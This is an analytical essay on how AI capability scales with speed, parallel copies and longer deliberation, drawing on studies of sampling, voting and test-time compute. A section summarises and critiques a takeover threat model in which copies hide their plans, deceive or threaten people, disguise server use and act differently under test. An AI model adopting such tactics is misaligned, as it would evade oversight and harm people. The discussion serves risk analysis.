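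One reply is that only the automated part of a defence speeds up. Suppose software takes 30 seconds to flag a problem and a person takes ten minutes to decide how to respond. If both the system and the software that monitors it become ten times faster, the total delay falls only from 630 seconds to 603, and the number of wrong actions the system takes during that delay rises more than ninefold. Wiener expected trouble wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A fast monitor that reports to a slow person is one such case.

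The company could let the monitor stop the system without asking anyone. That works well for a clear-cut rule such as a spending limit, but less well when the monitor has to judge whether an action is harmful, because faster hardware won't help it catch a kind of error it doesn't recognise. If a hundredfold speedup also means a hundred times as much activity to check, the monitor will raise a hundred times as many false alarms, and people may start to ignore them, much as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

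Attackers also have fewer constraints. The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though it adds that they can still do much with it. One difference is that an attacker whose agent fails 99 times can try again, while a defender whose agent makes one bad change to a hospital's computers may shut down the hospital. Knight's attempted repair shows how a hasty response can spread a fault. Defenders therefore have good reason to test a fix before they install it, and the organisation stays exposed while they do.

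This imbalance doesn't have to last. A defender who repairs a flaw before anyone attacks it doesn't need to react quickly, and Horne's figures suggest that AI is already speeding up such repairs. But he also warned that flaws people have tolerated for far too long can now be found and exploited on an unprecedented scale. Which side gains more from speed depends partly on how quickly organisations install the repairs. On many computers, someone still has to schedule the update, check that nothing has broken and restart the machine.

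Another option is to leave the defenders as they are and make the fast system wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. This gives up much of the time the speedup was meant to save, since every important step might spend ten minutes in a queue. A company may accept that delay for payments or changes to a power grid, but a trading firm that waits will lose to firms that don't, and an attacker has no reason to wait.

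## What many copies of one policy can and cannot do

An attacker's agent that fails 99 times may succeed on the hundredth attempt without having become any better at its job. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for a single problem. The average chance over a set of problems is the policy's expected *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

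| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If attempts are independent, a hundred copies that make one attempt each have the same chance of at least one success as one copy that makes a hundred attempts in a row on a machine a hundred times faster. Both take as long as one ordinary attempt, so it makes no difference whether extra computing power goes into copies or into a speedup. Either can greatly raise the chance of success when *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, but neither helps when *p* is zero.

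Repetition adds nothing for a deterministic program, but language models usually pick each token partly at random, so their attempts differ. Such a model can in principle give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. But if *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is one in a trillion, a 99 percent chance of at least one success takes about 4.6 trillion attempts, which is too expensive to be practical.

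### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows in practice by having language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they stopped at 250 attempts because each attempt involves a long series of steps. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 percent in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt.

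Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27 percent on a set of mathematics problems to 57 percent after 10,000 attempts. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent, while all eight Pythia models stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Newer models have long since surpassed these scores, but the results still show that 10,000 attempts can make a very weak policy moderately useful on some problems and not help at all on others.

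The simple formula overestimates these gains when it is applied to an average success rate. If every bug had given DeepSeek's model a 15.9 percent chance, ten attempts would have fixed 82 percent of them, and 250 would have fixed practically all. In fact, 250 attempts fixed 56 percent, because some bugs were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, two or more attempts always give less coverage if the problems differ in difficulty than if they are all equally hard.

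### Knowing which attempt is right

Someone with 10,000 answers still has to pick one. If a computer can check them, as it can check a formal proof, it can find a correct answer whenever the attempts include one. Without such a check, most of the gain from extra attempts is lost. On the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.44 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer without knowing the solution: the most common answer, the answer a second model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement that any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

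A better checker would have had sound reasoning to look for. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found over 90 percent of it sound, so the model had rarely just guessed right.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. For 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, the tests could give different verdicts on the same code. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why even a small error rate matters. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 90 that are correct and 99 that are wrong, so fewer than half of the accepted answers are right. Running more copies produces more accepted answers but doesn't change the share that are right.

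In some tasks, no separate check is needed to tell which attempt worked. An attacker trying to break into a server knows at once when an attempt has succeeded, so high coverage is enough as long as the failed attempts don't reveal the attack. But a general who asks a thousand copies for a battle plan has to choose one before knowing which would win, because an army can carry out only one plan.

### When the most common answer is wrong

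Voting works well if a model's wrong answers are scattered. If a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, a vote among many attempts almost always picks the right answer. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, adding copies makes the final answer worse. A single attempt is still right 30 percent of the time, and ten attempts include a right answer 97 percent of the time, but a large vote almost always picks the wrong one.

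Bay and Yearick generalize this. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They call this limit the *modal ceiling*.

In a public record of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. Single attempts were right about 27 percent of the time. Voting reached 45 percent after about 64 attempts and hardly improved after that, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, reached 88 percent. On 43 percent of the problems, therefore, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote didn't return it. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but voting did better than that because wrong answers were often scattered, so the right answer could win without a majority.

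### Copies that share their mistakes

Asking a second copy is less informative if it tends to fail on the same problems as the first. Survey statisticians deal with a similar difficulty when they interview several people in one household, whose opinions tend to be alike. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two attempts at the same problem, *n* attempts give as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

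independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*, which Bay and Yearick call the *correlation ceiling*. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine independent ones, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number is worth more than ten.

This ceiling limits how precisely one can measure a model's average accuracy, not how many problems the model can solve. In the data from Brown and colleagues, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information about accuracy on the whole benchmark as two independent attempts would. The correlation arose because some problems were harder than others. In the record of 256 attempts, Bay and Yearick also found almost no drift in a model's success rate on the same problem from one session to the next, with a correlation of about 0.0007.

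*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows by counterexample that the correlation ceiling is not a limit on coverage. It compares two imaginary models that are both right 10 percent of the time on average and both have a correlation of 0.1. The first has at least a small chance of solving practically every problem, so its coverage eventually approaches 100 percent. The second has a 19 percent chance on about 53 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest, so its coverage never exceeds 53 percent. In both cases, the limit on coverage is the share of problems on which *p* is greater than zero.

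Correlated errors can also weaken a committee of different models. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine models acted as judges. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. In a committee of identical copies, all the members also favour the same answer, so adding more copies can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

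### Why each gain costs more than the last

On a single problem where *p* is 1 percent, every 69 additional attempts halve the chance that the problem remains unsolved. The unsolved share of a set of problems does not keep halving at a steady rate, because the first attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones.

Bay and Yearick work this out for success chances that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to *n*^−*α*. At that point, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if *α* is 1, four times as many if *α* is 0.5, and about ten times as many if *α* is 0.3. The exponent *α* is small if many problems are nearly impossible for the model.

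In the last case, a thousand times as many copies would halve the unsolved share three times, for example from 40 percent to 5 percent. This is a large gain from an unchanged policy, but halving the share again would take ten thousand times the original number of copies. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, the unsolved share stops falling before then.

### What sixteen attempts leave open

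Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that a company generally can't determine what a thousand copies of a model could do by trying each problem 16 times and extrapolating, however many problems it tests.

Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. If it has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, a second attempt would raise the share solved to 75 percent. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, a second attempt would add nothing. Trying the same problems twice would distinguish these cases, but trying more problems once each would not, no matter how many were tested.

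In general, *n* attempts per problem can be used to estimate the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*^*n*. Coverage after *k* attempts depends on the averages of all powers up to *p*^*k*. If *k* is greater than *n*, some of these averages are missing, and the data are usually consistent with a range of coverage values.

Singh and Singh calculated these ranges for the Llama-3 models from the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. The table shows what share of problems the models could leave unsolved after 1,000 attempts, judging from tests with 16 or 64 attempts per problem. Singh and Singh assumed that there were enough problems to eliminate ordinary sampling error.

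| Benchmark and model | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | Value from the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% | 6.7% |
| MATH, 70 billion parameters | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% | 3.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics, 70 billion | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Competitive programming, 70 billion | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

In the second row, 16 attempts per problem are too few to show whether a thousand copies would leave one problem in 13 unsolved or one in 35,000. With 64 attempts, almost none of that uncertainty remains, but Singh and Singh warn that this depends on how the success chances are spread, so other benchmarks may need more attempts.

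Even 10,000 attempts can't prove that *p* is zero. The larger Llama model never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems. If it had one chance in 50,000 of solving a problem on each attempt, there would be an 82 percent chance that the problem remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but 250,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it. If the task were dangerous, a policy with no successes in a test might be unable to do it, or might succeed once somebody ran enough copies.

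Forecasters can extrapolate by assuming a shape for the unseen part of the curve, as Jones and colleagues do when they predict rare behaviour. Singh and Singh don't object to such forecasts, but they show that the assumption matters. The beta distribution they fitted to these data somewhat overestimated the remaining failures of both models on MATH and of the larger model on competitive programming. On the grade-school problems, it underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85.

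### Copies that divide the work

Copies can each take part of a job and exchange results instead of repeating each other's attempts. Bostrom calls a very powerful system of this kind a *collective superintelligence*. It is best at tasks that split into separate parts, and people can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.

The reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 5*, compares running many copies with running one copy faster. A group can work only on tasks that it can divide, it spends more effort on communication, and it can't finish any single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind. Suppose a problem needs ten hours of thought, and two of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred copies would need at least two hours and five minutes, while one copy running a hundred times faster would need six minutes.

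The summary concludes that a fast mind can generally do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. It considers one exception, a group whose members know different things and approach a problem in different ways. Copies of one policy lack that advantage at first because they start with the same knowledge and habits. Giving them different data or instructions can provide some of it. Hutter likewise observes that adding individuals does not necessarily improve decisions.

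Communication takes more effort as a group grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 950 form 450,775. A coordinator reduces this to one connection per agent but can become a bottleneck. For example, in the *ROAR* shooting games, the time a central controller took could cancel its benefit.

A fair comparison between many attempts by a weaker model and fewer by a stronger one gives both the same budget. Brown and colleagues compared independent attempts by Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At equal computation, the smaller model made more attempts and had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming. On price, five attempts by DeepSeek's model fixed 29.62 percent of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for $10.80, while single attempts by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.70 percent for $51. More attempts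 can make up for a weaker model when it has a reasonable chance of solving each problem and a test can identify its successes.

Human science is a much larger example of minds dividing work, though people disagree about what it shows. In the discussion below the summary, the commenter PhilGoetz says that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames poor organisation, arguing that science can't absorb most of what scientists produce. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first. One, who worked on graphene, says each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before. Both explanations suggest that a million copies of a good scientist would achieve far less than a million times as much as one, but better organisation could avoid part of the loss only if PhilGoetz is right.

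### 950 agents and a DNA database

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a massive DNA database. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the agents found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses.

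This kind of search suits many copies because each can examine its own share of the sequences without waiting for the others. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the system's function is unknown, and more agents can't speed up the laboratory experiments needed to determine it.

It is also unclear how new the finding was. According to Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen expert, the finding matched work that he and his colleagues had shared with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He says he described the system in 2022 and suspects the AI took his ideas (Martínez Ron, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, 2026).

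Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mestre has cast doubt on the claim that Claude made the discovery independently.

If Mestre did describe the system in 2022 and the agents found it independently, that would show that many copies can match a specialist in this kind of search, but not that they can make discoveries people can't. If Anthropic's scientists pointed the agents in the right direction, they deserve part of the credit. In either case, we still wouldn't know how much the number of agents contributed. Anthropic could measure that by comparing this search with one by 95 agents running ten times as long, or with one by 950 agents that don't exchange results.

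### Several hundred million workers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

Karnofsky argues from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever created the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked around the clock, they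 would work about as many hours as 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs.

The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

The initial number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run one copy. If training took only 10^26 operations and running a copy took as much compute as before, there would be about 30,000 copies in the first year. That is about as many people as a large company employs, and the number would have to grow a great deal before Karnofsky's comparison with the world's workforce applied.

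The argument also depends on what each copy can do. Karnofsky's copies can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, including research and long-term planning. His argument therefore shows that a human-level policy might be dangerous in large numbers without becoming any smarter, but not that large numbers make a more limited policy dangerous. For example, three hundred million copies of a chess program that searches to depth six would be no threat to anyone.

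### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate and share an aim, and leaves the question of why they would turn against people to later essays. He discusses how they would coordinate only in a footnote, where he says there seem to be many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. Email would let 300 million copies exchange messages, but they would still need a way to determine which plan to follow, who should do what, and which messages to trust.

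Being copies would help with some of this. *Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals among the possible benefits of duplication, and a copy can predict what another will do by considering what it would do in the same situation. But copies share an aim only if their policy directs them all towards the same outcome in the world, regardless of whom they work for. Two copies of a chess program try to beat each other, and if an AI system served whichever client it worked for, its copies could end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

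One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against people. This is a stronger assumption than agreement among copies of one system, because competing companies' systems would be trained differently and might have different goals from one another.

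The copies would also have to avoid shutdown. Karnofsky expects them to behave well most of the time while they look for property where they could run servers safely. They might recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening people, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. He compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning.

Such a plan would be hard to keep secret, for the same reason that many attempts make a rare success likely. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, about 300 would reveal it. Karnofsky expects some copies to cause trouble early, but doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using AI. He may be right if people treat each incident as a separate malfunction. But investigators who suspected a common cause could test one copy in the same situation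 thousands of times, and their findings would apply to every other copy, unless the policy behaves differently when it recognises a test.

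## How much longer deliberation changes a decision

Longer deliberation may lead to answers that no short attempt would reach, while running more copies of a policy gives it more chances to produce an answer that a single attempt might have produced. Games offer the clearest evidence, because researchers can keep a trained program fixed and vary only how much it searches before each move.

### One Go network, with and without search

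DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play without search by choosing the most probable move. With search, it first explores many continuations in repeated passes. Each pass follows moves that have led to good positions so far, or moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates its estimate of every move that led there. After the last pass, the program is most likely to play the move it has explored most.

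*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared a Go-playing network with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time. The standard Elo formula, extrapolated to this gap of 2,130 points, predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

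The network alone is still a good player. Its rating was close to that of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion and was rated 3,144 with its own search.

Search also helped train the network. After each round of practice games, training brought the moves the network favored before searching closer to those favored by the search. Later versions could therefore find some moves without searching that earlier versions had found only by searching.

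### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

A recent chess program shows how the gain from more search shrinks as the search grows. For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network and tested it against the chess engine Stockfish with different amounts of search per move. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
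|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points. Part of the slowdown may also come from running searches in parallel. At the two largest budgets, the program ran 4 and 16 searches at a time, so each one started without the results of the others.

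Braun measures deliberation in searches rather than seconds, so a faster computer wouldn't change any rating in the table, as with the depth-six player. More deliberation raises the same network's rating by almost 1,600 points. In a turn-based setting, then, deliberating longer can change which action the system chooses, but running faster can't.

Older chess programs gained at a similar rate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Programmers also improved their methods over that period, so computing power explains only part of the gain. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated 200 points for a tenfold increase in hardware speed, or about 60 per doubling. Tournament programs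 play against a clock, so they use extra speed to search more before each move.

Deliberation can also make up for less training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured this trade-off for programs playing on a 9×9 board. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed about a fifteenth of the search during play to reach the same strength. The trade-off is limited because a program must search at least one position, and each trained network's strength levels off once its search is large enough.

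Language models trade training computation for computation in use at a roughly similar rate. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation in use to match the original. Here too, performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released. The best results therefore required both heavy training and long deliberation.

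### Why a long chain of reasoning differs from many short ones

A language model passes each new token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can compute before it has to write something down. Written reasoning avoids this limit by letting the model write an intermediate result, read it back along with everything before it, and use it in the next step. Independent attempts can't build on one another's results in this way, because each starts again from the question.

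*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to isolate the effect of longer deliberation. Two separate paths each run through a series of numbered points. The model receives all the links between neighbouring points in scrambled order and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. The natural method is to follow the links from the starting point, one at a time.

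Mirtaheri and colleagues consider a model that can learn about the paths only by looking up one point's neighbours at a time. They prove that *L* − 1 lookups are always enough for paths of length *L*, but that with (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the model is right exactly half the time. For paths of length 20, an attempt with 19 lookups always succeeds, and an attempt with nine is no better than a coin toss. Voting among many nine-lookup attempts does not help, because voting amplifies a tendency towards the right answer and these attempts have none.

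Real language models may not reason in lookups, and the paper acknowledges that no theory directly supports the assumption that they do. But three 32-billion-parameter models behaved much as the theory predicts on a related puzzle with forks in the paths. They needed about a thousand tokens of reasoning to do noticeably better than chance, and extra attempts helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, extra attempts could be a better use of additional computation than making the chains longer.

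*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) claims more broadly that many important problems in reasoning, planning and simulation need more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation alone won't solve them. It also raises the question of whether the industry should invest in faster processors and not just more parallel ones.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested how far this holds on ordinary questions by giving both methods the same number of tokens. Five open models made three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. In the first method, the attempts were independent and the most common answer was chosen. In the second, the model started each new attempt from its previous ones and tried to improve on them. The second method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one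 narrow loss.

The largest gap appeared on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. With six attempts, Qwen3-235B answered 76.7 percent of the questions correctly when it built on its earlier work and 30.0 percent when it voted among independent attempts. On graduate-level science questions, the advantage of building on earlier work with six attempts ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points across the five models.

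The token limit explains some of this. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem can't finish in any number of independent 4,096-token attempts, but it can if each attempt continues from the last. The mathematics exam has only 30 questions, so the percentages are rough. Equal numbers of tokens also don't mean equal computation, because each new token takes more to produce when the model has a longer text to read back.

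Sequential reasoning also has a clear advantage over voting when a task has many steps that the model must carry out in order. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on such tasks with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the model generated enough answers at each turn to match the number of tokens its reasoning would have used, and a vote selected one of them. Voting improved results only marginally, far less than reasoning did. The paper contrasts this with mathematics and common-sense questions, where other researchers had found voting highly competitive.

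The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the comparison with much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit many answers during each attempt. An attempt counted as solved if any answer was right. The table first shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the usual limit to the largest one tested, then compares one attempt at the largest budget with ten attempts with a tenth of that budget each.

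| Benchmark | Increase in budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
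| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because the usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. Its answers are graded against a doctor's checklist, and a model that keeps rereading its own advice gets no sign of what it has left out.

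Ten short attempts beat one long attempt on all five benchmarks, which seems to contradict Sharma and Chopra. One reason is that the last column shows coverage, which assumes that somebody can recognise the best of the ten answers, while Sharma and Chopra used voting to choose one. The other reason is that a tenth of several million tokens is often enough to finish the task. With smaller budgets, a single long attempt did better on tasks that require extended work. Splitting the budget helped only above roughly 9 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench. This fits the path puzzle result that extra attempts help only once each is long enough to make progress.

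Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the test had only twelve problems. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often benefit more from a single long attempt. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that extra budget should go into individual answers, because each further success from independent attempts takes more and more compute.

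Models can also get stuck during long attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the models got no feedback on whether their answers were right, more than 90 percent of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way before the models ran out of tokens.

### Long tasks and what the tokens pay for

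A larger token budget makes the most difference on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

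The limit matters because longer tasks require more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In earlier results from March 2026, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. As with the chess ratings, steady progress requires exponentially growing budgets, but the gain per doubling did not shrink in these tests.

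Like higher effort settings, these budgets can allow more actions as well as more thought, and the mix depends on the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on τ²-bench, a customer-service test, higher effort increased the number of tokens but hardly changed the number of turns, so almost all of the increase was in deliberation per decision. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, higher effort led to more turns, so the agent took more actions too.

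Raising a model's effort setting sometimes barely changes how long it thinks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) measured the length of two models' reasoning at different effort levels and found almost no difference on arithmetic and modest differences on harder tasks. The paper suggests that the setting works more like an upper limit, while training largely determines how long the model thinks about each problem. So if higher effort had no effect in an experiment, the model may not have thought any longer.

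A more direct method, *budget forcing*, keeps the model reasoning. Whenever the model is about to stop, the software removes the marker that would end the reasoning and can add "Wait". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) did this up to six times per question and found that results improved with longer reasoning, at least to some extent.

AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, and less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable. That would explain the flat result on HealthBench. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning also didn't reliably help with questions that depend on knowledge, and sometimes made the answers worse. Thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned,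 and it can lead the model to settle on a guess.

### When more thinking makes the answer worse

A second look at an answer can fix a mistake or introduce one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the balance in a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes the overall accuracy by

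(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

which is positive only if *p* is less than *r*/(*r* + *d*). Suppose revision corrects 20 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones. The break-even point is then 80 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent gains 7.5 points, and one that starts at 95 percent loses 3.75. The same habit of second-guessing can therefore help with hard questions and hurt with easy ones.

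In their experiments, revision made little difference on problems with a single final answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7 percent of 60 hard mathematics problems at the first attempt and 80.0 percent after criticising and revising its work. When it wrote three independent answers and chose among them, it solved 86.7 percent, at nearly twice the cost of revision. A second model, Qwen3-Next, fell from 51.7 to 50.0 percent with either method. These results are much less favourable to sequential work than Sharma and Chopra's, perhaps because the first answer could already use up to 131,072 tokens, which left less to gain from another round.

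On tasks that involve operating apps, Flash completed 49 percent when it worked without interruption, but only 34 percent when it stopped to review its progress after every two steps. Actions in these tasks can have lasting effects, so bad advice from a review can do damage that a later review can't undo.

Longer reasoning can also draw a model's attention to the wrong things. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to provoke this. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning budget grew, and its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable in the same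 test.

In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. This again suggests that long reasoning is most likely to go wrong when the model has no outside information to correct it.

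Some of the largest declines in accuracy are harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues had DeepSeek's R1 answer each fruit question five times, with five distracting statements in the question, and ranked the answers by length. Accuracy fell from 70 percent for the shortest answers to 30 percent for the longest. But the model may have written a longer answer because it was already confused, in which case the length didn't cause the error. The same caution applies to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), which found that voting among only the first attempts to finish can beat voting among all of them. The tests with a set budget are better evidence, and they show smaller and more mixed effects. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

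### Harmful and cautious choices

If deliberation can change which action a model chooses, it can also change whether the action is harmful. The evidence so far is mixed on whether it makes harm more or less likely. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested whether models recommend deception, and found that they tended to be more honest when they reasoned first, especially when they reasoned for longer. Moral reflection may not be the cause, because the text of the reasoning didn't reliably predict the final choice, and small disturbances could also turn a deceptive answer into an honest one. The paper suggests that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any extra processing tends to change them.

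More reasoning also seemed to make one model less susceptible to commercial pressure. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a mandate to put profit first made OpenAI's o4-mini about 20 percentage points more likely to make permissive choices at low and default effort, but only 3 points more likely at high effort. The test was preliminary, with ten trials per condition. Three other models, which had resisted the pressure earlier, did so at every effort level.

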